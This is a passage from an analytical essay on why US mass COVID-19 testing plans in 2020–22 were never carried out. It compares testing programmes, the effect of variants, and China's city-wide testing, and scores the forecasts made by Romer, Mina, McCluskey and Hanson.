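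It makes sense for an individual to test only when the virus is common. When one person in 5,000 is infected, a test will almost certainly be negative, and a family with 25 tests and no promise of more has good reason to save them. But a programme used this way fails to reach zero infections. In the worked example based on Atkeson's model, testing removed a fixed share of transmission however few people were dying. If people test this way, that share shrinks as the epidemic does, because they drop testing, like other precautions, when the danger passes. Testing then lowers the peak of a wave but does very little between waves, when infections are few and easiest to eliminate. The AIER article predicted this in 2020.

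The households were using the free tests for a different purpose from the one the organisers intended. Smaller kits would probably have encouraged even more saving. In four later communities, in Kentucky, Indiana, Georgia and Hawaii, each kit contained only eight tests, according to *Use of a Digital Assistant to Report COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-test Results*. Monthly deliveries might have worked better, because a family that expects another box has less reason to save the tests it has.

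### Frequency, compulsion and isolation

| Programme | How often people tested | Pressure to test | What happened after a positive result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Cornell and Duke, 2020–21 | Once or twice a week, sometimes more | Required of students | University housing, meals and online classes | Few infections for most of the year, with some outbreaks |
| Slovakia, autumn 2020 | Once or twice in total | No work without a negative test | Ten days' compulsory quarantine for the household | Large fall, followed by a rebound within weeks |
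| Liverpool, November 2020 to January 2021 | Often just once in the first month | None | Legal duty to isolate, £500 for some people on low incomes | Fewer admissions, mainly in the first month |
| England, from April 2021 | Twice a week on offer, far less in practice | Little, except in schools | Legal duty to isolate until February 2022 | No good estimate; large waves continued |
| Say Yes! COVID Test, 2021 | Three times a week on paper, a handful over the summer in Michigan | None | Advice to isolate | No published estimate among the main findings in two states; fewer recorded cases in Michigan |

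How long the effect of mass testing lasts seems to depend most on how often people are tested. Slovakia tested a larger share of its people than any voluntary programme did, but the benefit was gone within weeks because the testing stopped. Cornell tested continuously and kept infections low for two semesters.

Compulsion matters mainly because it gets people to test often. People tested every few days for months only where it was required. Where tests were free and optional, many people took one, but few kept to a schedule. China also used compulsion to test whole cities repeatedly. Fear can replace compulsion for a while, as it did in Michigan during the Delta wave, but it disappears as cases fall.

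The effect of support for isolation is the hardest to judge. The universities gave students the most help but also had the strictest rules and the most frequent tests, so their results cannot show how much free rooms and meals contributed. In Liverpool, fear of losing income kept people from testing, which suggests that better pay during isolation would have raised turnout in the neighbourhoods with the most infections. A fair trial of the Safra Center's approach would have offered frequent free tests, and full wages for anyone who tested positive, in some randomly chosen towns and not in others. No government ran such a trial. At $10 a test, testing a town of 50,000 people twice a week for three months would have cost about $13 million.

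## Vaccines, new variants and the end of the elimination goal, 2021 to 2022

By April 2021, when households in Pitt County began receiving free home tests, vaccines had become the country's main plan for ending the epidemic. Vaccination had begun on 14 December 2020 and needed many of the same nurses and car parks as testing. In January, Los Angeles closed the country's largest test site, at Dodger Stadium, so that staff could vaccinate up to 12,000 people a day there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. to turn Dodger Stadium into a COVID-19 vaccine site this week* (2021). The county was then averaging about 211 deaths a day, a record.

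Putting vaccination ahead of testing was probably the right choice, because a vaccine protects someone for months and a negative test is useful for only a day or two. Jeffrey Engel, of a national association of epidemiologists, told the Associated Press that a health department with only one nurse would have her vaccinate people, not test them. The article, which CBS News published as *Is Plunging Demand For COVID-19 Testing Putting Communities At Risk*, also reported a projection by Arizona State University researchers that the United States would be able to run nearly a billion tests a month by June. That is about 33 million a day, more than Romer had asked for and 25 times as many as Americans were then taking.

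Health guidelines told vaccinated people not to test unless they had symptoms, and demand for tests collapsed in May, according to Abbott (2021). *Maker of popular COVID test told factory to destroy inventory*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes how workers at Abbott's factory in Maine spent weeks that summer taking tests apart and stuffing them into garbage bags. Abbott replied that it had destroyed only components, not finished tests, and that the components had seven months of shelf life left when most foreign governments required at least nine.

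### The low of June 2021

The table gives seven-day averages. The summer low comes from the CDC's *COVID Data Tracker Weekly Review* (2021), and the other figures come from *Trends in Disease Severity and Health Care Utilization* by Iuliano, Brunkard and colleagues (2022).

| Period | Cases a day | Deaths a day | People fully vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter peak, January 2021 | 250,335 | 3,422 | 1.5 million |
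| Summer low, June to early July 2021 | 11,472 | 167 | 160 million by mid-July |
| Delta peak, August to September 2021 | 164,249 | 1,924 | 178 million |
| Omicron, 15 January 2022 | 798,976 | 1,854 and rising | 207 million |

New cases stayed well above zero even at the summer low, when the United States recorded about twice as many per person as South Korea had at the peak of its first outbreak, in February 2020.

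The Safra Center's plan had its best chance in early July 2021. The center wanted 2,500 tests a day for each daily death, or about 420,000 a day at that point, and laboratories were running 507,000. It also wanted 300 tracers for each daily death, or about 50,000, half the number in its April 2020 roadmap. These rules were somewhat out of date, because most older people had been vaccinated and each death represented more infections than before. Still, the country could have come close to meeting them. President Biden's goal for the Fourth of July was instead for 70% of adults to have had at least one vaccine dose. By 15 July, 67.9% had.

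Cases had more than doubled by then. The low did not last, partly because the Delta variant spread more easily than the original virus. Delta caused an estimated 58% of infections in the two weeks to 3 July. Adding past infections to the 48% of Americans who were fully vaccinated gives a rough estimate that 60% were immune. At that level of immunity, the original virus, with an R0 of 2.5, would have had an R of 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, even if everyone had gone back to normal life. Delta had an R0 of about 5, so its R would have been 2. Immunity was also much lower in some counties than in others, and people had become less careful as deaths fell.

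Delta spread more slowly than that. Cases multiplied by 14 in the ten weeks to the end of August. *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) puts the average time between one patient's symptoms and those of the next at 3.6 days for Delta. At that interval, the growth in cases implies an average R of only about 1.15. By this calculation, testing half the country twice a week would have stopped the wave even if only 50% of those who tested positive had isolated. Growth was faster in July, before people became more cautious again in August, so a real programme would have had to achieve more than the average suggests. But with half the population vaccinated, testing still had a chance of working against Delta.

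### How variants raised the bar

The new variants raised the share of transmission that a country had to prevent, 1 − 1/R0. *The effective reproductive number of the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2* (Liu and Rocklöv, 2022) gives an average R0 of 5.08 for Delta. For Omicron, it gives an average of 8.2 in its summary and 9.5 in its results, based on estimates between 5.5 and 24. The table uses 5 for Delta and 8 for Omicron. Its last two columns apply the earlier estimates of how much transmission testing prevents, and assume that everyone tests and isolates, with no immunity or other precautions.

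| Virus | R0 | Share of transmission to prevent | R with weekly tests | R with tests twice a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Delta | 5 | 80% | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Omicron | 8 | 87.5% | 2.88 | 1.60 |

A higher R0 leaves less room for failure. A testing programme could miss 40% of transmission with the original virus and still work, but only 20% with Delta and 12.5% with Omicron. If a fifth of people infected with Delta ignored their results, the rest of the programme would have to work perfectly.

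Most people had some immunity by the time Omicron arrived, but the variant could still infect many of them. Liu and Rocklöv put Omicron's average R at 3.4 under real conditions, with existing immunity and precautions. Bringing that down to 1 would require preventing 71% of transmission. If every American had tested twice a week and 80% of those who tested positive had isolated, R would still have been about 1.2.

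Universities had the best testing programmes in the country, but most could not expand them in time. *An epidemiological modeling framework to inform institutional-level response to infectious disease outbreaks* notes that universities had about a month between Omicron's arrival and the spring semester to find more kits, equipment and staff. Collecting more samples without more laboratory capacity would only have delayed the results.

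The newer variants also left less time to detect infections before they spread. Xu and colleagues found the average time from infection to symptoms fell from 6.5 days for the original virus to 4.6 for Delta and 3.5 for the first version of Omicron. People also became contagious sooner. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* assumes this took 5.5 days with the original virus, 4 with Delta and 1.5 with Omicron. Someone who tests every four days and catches Omicron will often be contagious by their next test. In that paper's model, a shorter time between infection and becoming contagious makes an epidemic harder to control even if R0 stays the same.

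Slow results also do more damage when the virus peaks sooner after infection. In *Enhanced testing can substantially improve defence*, Petrie, Hay and colleagues (2025) modelled people who take PCR tests and isolate perfectly after a positive result. If the virus peaks nine days after infection, waiting 20 hours for a result instead of 10 multiplies the remaining transmission by 1.6. If it peaks after three days, the factor is 3.2.

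More frequent tests and faster results can compensate for a more contagious variant, according to *Modeling the Influence of Vaccine Administration on COVID-19 Testing Strategies*. In its simulations, testing against such variants helped most in populations where many people were already vaccinated. A national programme of such frequent testing would have needed hundreds of millions of tests a week and a way to make people take them, both of which China had.

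### Testing whole cities in China

China ended its first epidemic in the spring of 2020 mainly with lockdowns and travel bans. From January 2021 it also responded to new outbreaks by testing whole cities, usually several times. *Marginal effects of public health measures and COVID-19 disease burden in China* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that China's laboratories could eventually process more than 100 million tubes a day. With ten people's swabs in each tube, that was enough to test a billion people a day.

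Pooling works best when infections are rare. If one person in 1,000 is infected, about 1% of ten-person tubes test positive, and retesting everyone in those tubes brings the total to 11 tests per 100 people. If one person in 100 is infected, the total rises to about 20 tests, and the laboratory has far more people to call back. China therefore had a strong reason to start testing as soon as it found a case.

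Testing was only one part of China's containment system, which *Assessing the feasibility of sustaining SARS-CoV-2 local containment in China* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes. Infected people went to hospital, and their close contacts spent at least 14 days in a quarantine centre. Officials locked down the residential block of each infected person until 14 days after its last case, and tested everyone inside three times. They suspended public transport in any neighbourhood with more than five infections. Travellers from abroad had to quarantine on arrival.

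*Modelling the pulse population-wide nucleic acid screening* reports that by October 2022 China had ended more than 100 separate outbreaks, including several caused by Delta, most of them in about a month. This is the best evidence that a large country can keep infections near zero for years with mass testing and isolation. But China usually began with a handful of infections, had nearly closed its border, and could order millions of people to stay at home. An American programme in November 2020 would have had none of these advantages and would have started with infections near a record peak.

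The system failed in Shanghai in spring 2022. Testing the city's 24 million residents took two days, and getting the results took at least another day, according to *Policy choices for Shanghai responding to challenges of Omicron*. The number of infected people could double in those three days. Wang, Sun and colleagues estimate that R was 2.7 in Pudong, a large district of the city, before the lockdown. The government locked down the whole city for more than a month and had reported over 620,000 infections by 16 May.

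Researchers disagreed about whether more testing could have prevented this. Wang, Sun and colleagues simulated outbreaks of BA.2, the version of Omicron that reached Shanghai. They estimated a 4% chance of containing an outbreak with five rounds of testing across the affected district, plus tracing, masks and local lockdowns. Much stricter limits on movement raised the chance to 83%. In a model by Wang, Wu and colleagues, testing everyone every three days, with tracing and isolation, ended an Omicron epidemic without travel restrictions between cities, but testing every four days did not. The three-day programme would have required testing about 470 million people a day for as long as the outbreak lasted, and about 35 million people still caught the virus in the model.

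The tests were fairly cheap. In May 2022 the Chinese government capped the price of a pooled test at 3.5 yuan, about 50 US cents. At that price, testing the whole country every three days would cost around 600 billion yuan a year, or 0.5% of national output. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of COVID-19 screening strategy under China's dynamic zero-case policy* cites an estimate that China's first wave caused losses of 2,647 billion yuan. The greater strain in 2022 came from repeated lockdowns and the constant risk of more. In many cities, people also needed a negative test from the previous two or three days to ride the metro or enter a shop.

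In November 2022 cases in China reached a new record. A fire in an apartment building killed ten people in Urumqi, where many residents had spent months under lockdown, and protests followed in cities across the country. On 7 December the Chinese government ended most mass testing and let people with mild infections isolate at home. Most of the population probably caught the virus within two months. Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, while outside estimates of the total mostly range from one to two million.

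China had not used its time to vaccinate enough of its oldest people. In March 2022 only 51% of people over 80 had received a basic course of vaccine and 20% a booster, because the government had vaccinated healthy working-age adults first. Wang, Sun and colleagues projected that a single wave would kill between 730,000 and 1.08 million people if China reopened at that level of vaccination. They calculated that matching New Zealand's vaccination rates would prevent about two thirds of those deaths, and that also giving antiviral drugs to most high-risk patients would prevent around nine tenths.

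### What the delay was worth

Critics of elimination argued that it could only delay the virus's arrival. They were right that the virus would eventually arrive, since Australia, New Zealand, Hong Kong and China all had large epidemics in 2022. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how each place used the extra time.

Australia and New Zealand used the time gained by pursuing elimination to vaccinate. In mid-2021 Australia's governments agreed to relax restrictions once 70%, and then 80%, of people aged 16 and over were fully vaccinated. New Zealand gave up on elimination in October 2021, after seven weeks of lockdown failed to end a Delta outbreak in Auckland. It loosened its rules in December, when nearly 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two doses, and opened its border in stages during 2022. Delta partly determined when the two countries eased restrictions, but both had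 vaccinated most older people before the virus spread widely.

Early in the pandemic, death rates were much lower in countries that kept cases low. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* compares a year of deaths before mass vaccination with the number expected without a pandemic. Deaths were 3–6% below that number in Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, and at least 20% above it in the United States and Slovakia. For 2020 and 2021 together, *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* finds 2.1 fewer deaths than expected per 100,000 people in five places that explicitly pursued elimination or kept the virus out, and an average of 166.5 more than expected everywhere else.

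These figures may overstate the benefit of elimination, because they stop before the big Omicron waves and so include postponed deaths among those prevented. The totals for the end of 2022 are a better test. By then Australia had recorded about 65 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people and New Zealand about 45, compared with about 330 in the United States. Most of the deaths these countries avoided in 2020 and 2021 were therefore not just postponed.

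It is less clear how much of this a country that is not an island could have copied. Islands in general had far fewer excess deaths, at 65 per 100,000 compared with 194 elsewhere. Australia, like New Zealand, relied on closed borders and lockdowns instead of mass screening. South Korea and Norway did not eliminate the virus, but they kept cases low enough that deaths did not detectably rise in the year before mass vaccination.

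Hong Kong had very few COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, but it made poor use of the delay, and many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when Omicron arrived. About 4.5 million of its 7.4 million people caught the virus in early 2022, and roughly 9,000 died within a few months. Even so, its death rate in that wave was well below the American rate for the whole pandemic. China's death rate was also well below the American rate if outside estimates are right, though China's population is younger and the variant that finally spread there was milder than Delta.

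Pueyo, in *What Most People Still Get Wrong About COVID Management*, argues that aiming for zero cases made sense before vaccines but little sense afterwards. He adds that delaying the virus early on also gave doctors and governments time to learn how it spread and how dangerous it was. Atkeson's simulations support his first point, because in them temporary measures saved many lives only if a vaccine followed.

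Delaying infections by a few months would have saved many lives in the United States. About 260,000 Americans died of COVID-19 between 20 November 2020, when Mina described his plan to reporters, and the end of February 2021. Most were old enough to have early priority for vaccines. If testing had held R at or slightly below 1 through that winter, the country would still have had tens of thousands of cases a day, but many of those who died would have been vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus.

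## Scoring the forecasts and the rival explanations of their failure

The country never carried out the mass-testing plans, so high case counts alone don't refute the forecasts that depended on those plans. But the calculations behind some of these forecasts don't support their predictions, and later trials provide evidence about others.

| Forecast | Condition | Did the country meet it? | What happened | What follows |
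|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romer, April 2020: cases head for zero | Everyone tests every two weeks (25 million tests a day) | No, the peak was 2 million | Summer and winter waves | Untested, but two weeks is too long unless other precautions already hold R below about 1.7 |
| Safra Center, April 2020: whole economy open by August | 5 million tests a day by early June and 20 million by late July, with tracing and paid isolation | No, under 1 million all summer | Summer wave | Untested, and supply could not have grown that fast |
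| Tabarrok and Ohlhaver, May 2020: virus beaten by 4 July, or green zones nationwide by the end of summer | The May programme of the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, with 5 million tests a day | No | About 50,000 new cases a day on 4 July | The July date was impossible on the plan's own numbers; the later one was possible on paper |
| Mina, August 2020: outbreaks disappear in weeks | Everyone tests daily or every other day and isolates if positive | No | Record winter wave | Untested nationally, with some support from campuses that required frequent tests |
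| University of Colorado, November 2020: near-elimination within weeks | Half the country tests weekly | No | Record winter wave | Probably wrong even if the country had met the condition |
| Mina, November 2020: outbreak collapses by Christmas | Half the country tests every four days, starting at once | No, the tests did not exist | Close to 200,000 new cases a day at Christmas | A large fall was plausible if people isolated reliably and stayed careful |

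Anyone who wanted to know what to expect needed two numbers:

chance of success = chance that the country carries out the plan in time × chance that the plan then works

Suppose Mina's November plan had a 5% chance of being in place soon enough and, if it was, a 60% chance of working. The chance of a collapse in cases by Christmas was then 3%. The advocates argued at length about whether the plan would work but said very little about whether it would be in place in time.

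### Predictions without conditions

Fewer people tried to predict what would happen, and most of them did badly too. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, bet on the number of American deaths. *Is R0 < 1 yet?* (McCluskey, 2020) gives his reasons and quotes forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis estimated far fewer deaths. *Some forecasting for covid-19 has failed* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, pointed out that he made this estimate two months before co-writing a critique of failed epidemic forecasts.

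Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took the other side of McCluskey's bet. He set out his expectations in two essays, *Variolation (+ Isolation) May Cut Covid19 Deaths 3-30X* and *Time to Mitigate, Not Contain* (2020).

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis, 9 April 2020: fewer than 40,000 US deaths "this season" | The total passed 40,000 about ten days later | Wrong |
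| Metaculus, April 2020: about 2 million deaths worldwide in 2020 | About 1.9 million recorded deaths | Close |
| Metaculus, April 2020: recorded cases fall every quarter and level off in early 2021 at a tenth of the spring rate | More than four times the spring rate | Wrong by a factor of over 40 |
| McCluskey, spring 2020: fewer than 250,000 US deaths by 1 January 2022 | More than 800,000 | Wrong |
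| AIER article, spring 2020: people lose interest in testing as local cases fall | Testing fell with cases in early 2021, and Michigan households saved their kits until the Delta wave | Right, on thin evidence |
| Hanson, May 2020: pandemic policy will not get much better soon | No national testing programme and a record winter wave | Right |
| Hanson, spring 2020: a vaccine looks years away | Vaccination began in December 2020 | Wrong |

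Metaculus users' forecasts of deaths were close, but they badly misjudged the course of the epidemic. More testing explains some of the rise in recorded cases, but not a fortyfold error.

### McCluskey's bet with Hanson

McCluskey explained his bet on 14 April 2020, when fewer than 30,000 Americans had died of COVID-19. He started from the Metaculus forecast of 2 million deaths worldwide. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so an average country of its size would have about 80,000 deaths. The recorded American death rate was then about five times the world average, but McCluskey expected the gap to narrow as the virus reached India, Brazil and Indonesia. He was fairly comfortable betting that the United States would end up well within a factor of three of the average, which meant fewer than 240,000 deaths.

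The gap hardly narrowed. About 350,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in 2020, more than four times the figure for an average country. If McCluskey had multiplied 80,000 by five, the gap he could already see, he would have got 400,000 and wanted Hanson's side of the bet.

He also thought the epidemic was already shrinking. In late March he had been about 75% confident that R (which he called R0) was below 1. He expected masks, safer hospitals and less spread within households to lower it by at least another 20% by late April. Wuhan had lowered R to about 0.5, so he thought the United States could "survive a fair amount of incompetence". He shared Hanson's doubts about public agencies, but expected companies such as Google, Apple and LabCorp to do much of the testing and tracing.

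McCluskey was probably right about R that spring. Hanson noted in May that daily American deaths had halved in the six weeks since their peak, which implies an R of about 0.92, assuming a five-day generation time. But the bet required R to stay low after people relaxed, and R rose above 1 again in June. In July LabCorp warned customers that results might take four to six days.

McCluskey conceded his bet with Hanson in November 2020, more than a year before the deadline. In *1000 Covid Bet with Robin Hanson* (2020), another blogger reported paying Hanson $1,000 that month after losing a bet on the same threshold.

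In *I Lose My COVID Bet*, McCluskey (2020) wrote that his biggest mistake was expecting voters to care about results and unite against a common enemy, as they had in the Second World War. He thought he should have known that people accept natural deaths more readily than deaths caused by an enemy. A smaller mistake was expecting summer weather to make suppression fairly easy. The weather helped in Europe and the northern United States, but much less in the Sun Belt, and he concluded that air conditioning probably mattered more than he had assumed. He had also decided that the stock market was too pessimistic about the pandemic, and was a bit too quick to assume the same of other forecasters.

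He didn't change his mind about testing. He wrote that if governments had allowed fast, convenient tests, the country would have had good enough testing by midsummer and could probably have contained the virus without contact tracing. The midsummer date is hard to believe, because even in Germany and Britain, where regulators were more permissive, home tests did not come into general use until spring 2021.

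### Hanson's argument that containment is fragile

Hanson won the bet because he expected little of governments. In May 2020, a few hours before debating Pueyo, he argued that the United States should give up on containment, which he defined as keeping most people from being exposed before there was a vaccine. He said the country should settle for mitigation and try to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed.

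He compared containment to a mountain short cut made up of eight roads, some narrow and winding, and mitigation to a drive along two interstates. The short cut may look faster, but a tired driver with a poor sense of direction should stay on the interstates. To contain the virus, a country needs good rules about who can work and with what precautions. It also has to get tests to the right people, trace their contacts, decide whom to isolate and where, and coordinate all of this with its neighbours. Relaxing a lockdown can also go badly, but everyone already knows what life without one looks like.

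Hanson thought that putting Pueyo in charge, with an unlimited budget and the power to override most laws, would probably work much better than existing policy, though he feared what later politicians would do with such a precedent. But the agencies and politicians responsible for policy in the spring would still be responsible for it in the autumn, so he saw "no good reason to expect much better pandemic policy in the near future".

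He saw one possible way out. If many prominent people publicly backed a single detailed plan, preferably one copied from somewhere like Taiwan, politicians might be afraid to ignore it. Instead there were dozens of competing white papers, so whatever politicians did, they could later point to some expert who had recommended part of it.

A plan with six steps that must all succeed, each with an 80% chance, has a 26% chance of working. McCluskey replied to this argument that containment was much less fragile, because a country could do without some of the parts. This is true of different measures, since masks can make up for poor contact tracing. But within a testing programme, no step can replace another. A test does nothing to contain the virus if the regulator forbids it, nobody has built the factory to make it, nobody uses it, or the person who tests positive goes to work anyway.

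McCluskey thought the main obstacle was several factions with incompatible plans "fighting over the steering wheel". For a forecaster, that comes close to conceding Hanson's point, because a plan that would be easy for one group to carry out is still a bad choice when several groups are fighting for control.

In his essay, Hanson also makes an argument about cost, which is much stronger against lockdowns than against testing. He estimated that a lockdown costs about a third of income while it lasts. He put the harm at about three weeks of income if containment failed and half the population caught the virus, so nine weeks of lockdown would do as much damage. But Romer's testing plan would have cost $100 billion a year, or less than two days of national income. By Hanson's valuation, preventing about 8% of the harm would have covered that cost.

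Hanson also assumed that containment would have to last at least several years, until a vaccine was widely used. Vaccination began seven months later. He was right that the government would keep failing at testing, but it did very well at helping companies make vaccines, perhaps because vaccination required less of the public. Most of what people had to do was get two injections, whereas Mina's plan needed them to swab their noses every few days for months.

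### Was the plan never tried?

People usually blame the failure on one of four things: nobody tried the plan, the country could not produce enough tests, people would have become careless and offset the benefit, or politics got in the way. Production and politics explain why the tests did not arrive, while carelessness is relevant only to what would have happened if the tests had arrived.

The United States never tried mass testing nationally, but this is a weaker defence of the forecasts than it seems. Pitt County received enough free tests in 2021 to follow Mina's schedule for a month, and its organisers never reported the large fall in infections that his figures implied. Supporters can fairly answer that cases were already falling and many people were vaccinated. A randomized trial in November 2020 would have tested the forecasts much better.

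### Could the country have made enough tests?

In 2020 the United States almost certainly could not have made enough tests for the largest plans. According to *Enhanced testing can substantially improve defence against several types of respiratory virus*, no country except China could consistently test more than 0.1% of its people a day before vaccines. That figure is too low for the United States, which was testing about 0.3% a day by October, but Mina's plan required more than 12%.

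Britain's experience helps to separate this problem from American politics. The independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, examines what the UK did between January 2020 and June 2022. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that Britain developed a reliable test in January 2020 but had so little coordinated laboratory capacity that widespread community testing stopped by March. It also found that people who had to isolate received too little financial and practical support.

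The United States lost most of February to a faulty test kit. Britain had a good kit and still ran short of tests within weeks, so a working American kit would probably have only delayed the shortage. Both countries also failed to support isolation properly, despite having very different health systems.

A shortage of capacity and a shortage of orders can look the same from outside. A huge federal order in April 2020 would have produced many extra tests by winter if the problem was a shortage of orders, but few if it was a shortage of capacity. Companies in the federal RADx programme later supplied an average of about 8 million tests a day, which suggests that orders did increase supply but took a year or more to do so.

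### Would people have offset the benefit?

If Atkeson is right about behaviour, a moderately successful testing programme would have reduced infections only until people relaxed their precautions. Where voluntary testing worked, restaurant visits should have risen as infections fell, until R returned to about 1.

None of the trials can show whether this happened, because universities imposed rules on behaviour while they tested, and Slovakia and Liverpool changed their restrictions at around the same time. The phone data show that Americans responded to local deaths, so some offset is very likely. That is a reason to doubt the forecasts of near-zero cases, but not a reason to avoid buying tests.

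### Did politics block it?

The most detailed political account is *Failing the COVID Test* (2022) by Allen and Weyl, who helped write the plan. They blamed experts who answered only narrow questions, politicians who thought mainly about the election, and a divided public. In late March and early April 2020, they had asked CDC analysts how much testing it would take to suppress the virus and keep the economy open. The analysts said they had wondered too, but none of their superiors had asked. The analysts then did a rough calculation and got about the same answer as the Safra Center, 5 million tests a day.

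Allen and Weyl say that the case for a Pandemic Testing Board was on President Trump's desk on 17 April. Over the following week, they say, his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and Brett Giroir, who led the federal testing effort, seemed interested. On 27 April, the administration and Joe Biden's campaign both released plans for a large increase in testing. Allen and Weyl were delighted, but later wrote, "What fools we were." The White House had stopped engaging with them on testing the day the plans came out because, in their view, Trump could not adopt an idea that Biden had already endorsed.

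Two days later, the administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a vaccine programme with a structure very similar to the one they had proposed for testing. In May the House passed a bill with more support for testing and tracing. The bill also included money for mail-in voting, and the Senate refused to advance it.

Allen and Weyl acknowledge that they were guessing at the White House's motives from outside. In April Congress had already provided $25 billion for testing, the same amount that the Safra Center's supplement requested for tests and laboratories, so money for tests was not the main thing missing. But nobody placed the enormous orders for tests, and Congress did not provide the $30 billion the plan called for to support people in isolation.

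Party rivalry also doesn't explain why testing remained limited under Biden, although vaccines had made it less urgent by then.

Organisations that could afford testing also had little reason to push for wider access to it. Harvard and the National Basketball Association built their own testing programmes. In June 2020, Allen and Weyl's group asked the Association of American Universities to support a national suppression strategy. The association replied that this was outside its scope and that it was concentrating on federal relief funds. When the administration later announced a rule that would have forced many foreign students to withdraw, universities lobbied together and got it reversed within days.

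Glock (2022) blames planning itself, arguing that the country had a huge number of government plans, which often conflicted and could not adapt. This is close to Hanson's complaint about dozens of white papers and McCluskey's about factions. Most of these writers think the country had enough good ideas but nobody with the authority to choose one and overrule the others. The absence of a large buyer for tests in 2020 fits this explanation better than any that blames Trump alone.

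### Would it have been worth the cost?

Petrie and colleagues calculated what share of people would have to cooperate for testing to contain the original virus. They assumed daily PCR tests with results in eight hours. If R starts at 2.5, 61% of people would have to both test and isolate. If other precautions have already lowered R to 1.5, 34% would be enough, which the researchers considered achievable.

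The public could perhaps have achieved it, but the laboratories could not. If 80% of people who tested positive isolated, the lower figure would have required about 140 million laboratory tests a day, or 70 times the American peak. If results took three days, 61% cooperation would have lowered R only from 2.5 to 2.3.

Antigen tests do worse in this model than in the one by Larremore et al. Daily antigen tests prevent less transmission than daily PCR tests unless PCR results take more than a day or two. In November 2020 PCR results often took at least four days, so Mina's preference for antigen strips made sense at the time.

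Petrie and colleagues cite figures that allow a rough comparison of costs and benefits, though they did not make one themselves. By one estimate, the total harm from the pandemic in the United States was $16 trillion. Testing every American twice a week for a year would have cost less than 2% of that. The tests would have cost about $170 billion at $5 each, and people's time perhaps another $90 billion, at five minutes a test and $30 an hour.

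By their figures, testing would also have cost far less than closing schools. In their model, testing every three days prevents as much transmission as closing all schools and universities if half of people take part and isolate almost perfectly. Four months of this testing would have cost about $66 billion at $10 a test. They cite an estimate that closing American schools for four months cost $2.5 trillion in future productivity. In *The Mental Pitfalls of COVID*, Pueyo likewise counts testing, tracing and isolation among the measures that worked best and were quite cheap.

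Allen and Weyl claim more for their plan than it could have achieved. They calculate that if the United States had matched Australia's success, about 12,000 Americans would have died in 2020 instead of 350,000. But more than 40,000 had already died when the Safra Center published its roadmap, and about 125,000 had died by the end of June. A programme that worked perfectly from July could have saved at most about 225,000 lives that year.

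Pueyo argues that people should judge a past decision by what the decision-makers knew, because a bet with good odds can still lose. By that standard, the government should have bought the tests. Mina wanted about $15 billion for factories and a year's supply, which would have been worth spending for a 1% chance of preventing a tenth of the harm. But a forecaster who gave the tests that same 1% chance should have told people to expect a terrible winter.

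### Where the forecasts went wrong

The most common error was to treat something the country could do as something it probably would do. Romer defended his target by citing airport security, which is evidence that a country can build a huge system but little evidence of how quickly. The recent growth in testing was a better guide. Daily tests roughly doubled between April and early May 2020. Even if they had kept doubling every month, the country would not have reached 5 million a day until September, or 25 million until late November. Instead, they took eight months to grow sevenfold.

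Forecasters also held people's behaviour fixed, although anyone with the formula could have checked in 2020 how much a change in behaviour would matter. Mina's December figures imply an R of about 1.26 before testing. If half the country tests twice a week and 80% of those who test positive isolate, testing removes 32% of transmission, and infections fall. But they would grow again if R before testing rose above 1.47, a 17% increase. A few weeks of falling deaths and a holiday could easily have led people to relax that much.

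Small shortfalls also multiply, so slightly optimistic assumptions at each step produce a very optimistic forecast. If half the country tests twice a week and everyone who tests positive isolates, Mina's forecast holds, and 100 infections become 19 in a month. If 40% of people test, 70% of those who test positive isolate, and the tests prevent 70% of an infected person's transmission, 100 infections become about 108.

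Finally, advocates generalized from places that had succeeded. Wu, Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Aggressive containment, suppression, and mitigation of covid-19*, compared eight countries and argued that aggressive containment was the best strategy and was achievable without vaccines. Hanson had never denied that other places could do it, but he doubted that the United States would. Successes elsewhere could not show whether he was right, especially because the successful countries had started with far fewer infections.

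The lists of successful countries were also generous. In 2022 Allen and Weyl still counted Germany and Austria among the countries that had mobilized "very effectively" for testing and tracing, although both had large waves and long lockdowns in the winter of 2020–21.

Some supporters of testing avoided this mistake. In the journal *Inference*, Gurley, Lessler and colleagues defended testing, tracing and isolation against critics of contact tracing, citing decades of success against other outbreaks. But they expected a long fight, and wrote that "no single tool, even a vaccine, will end the pandemic".
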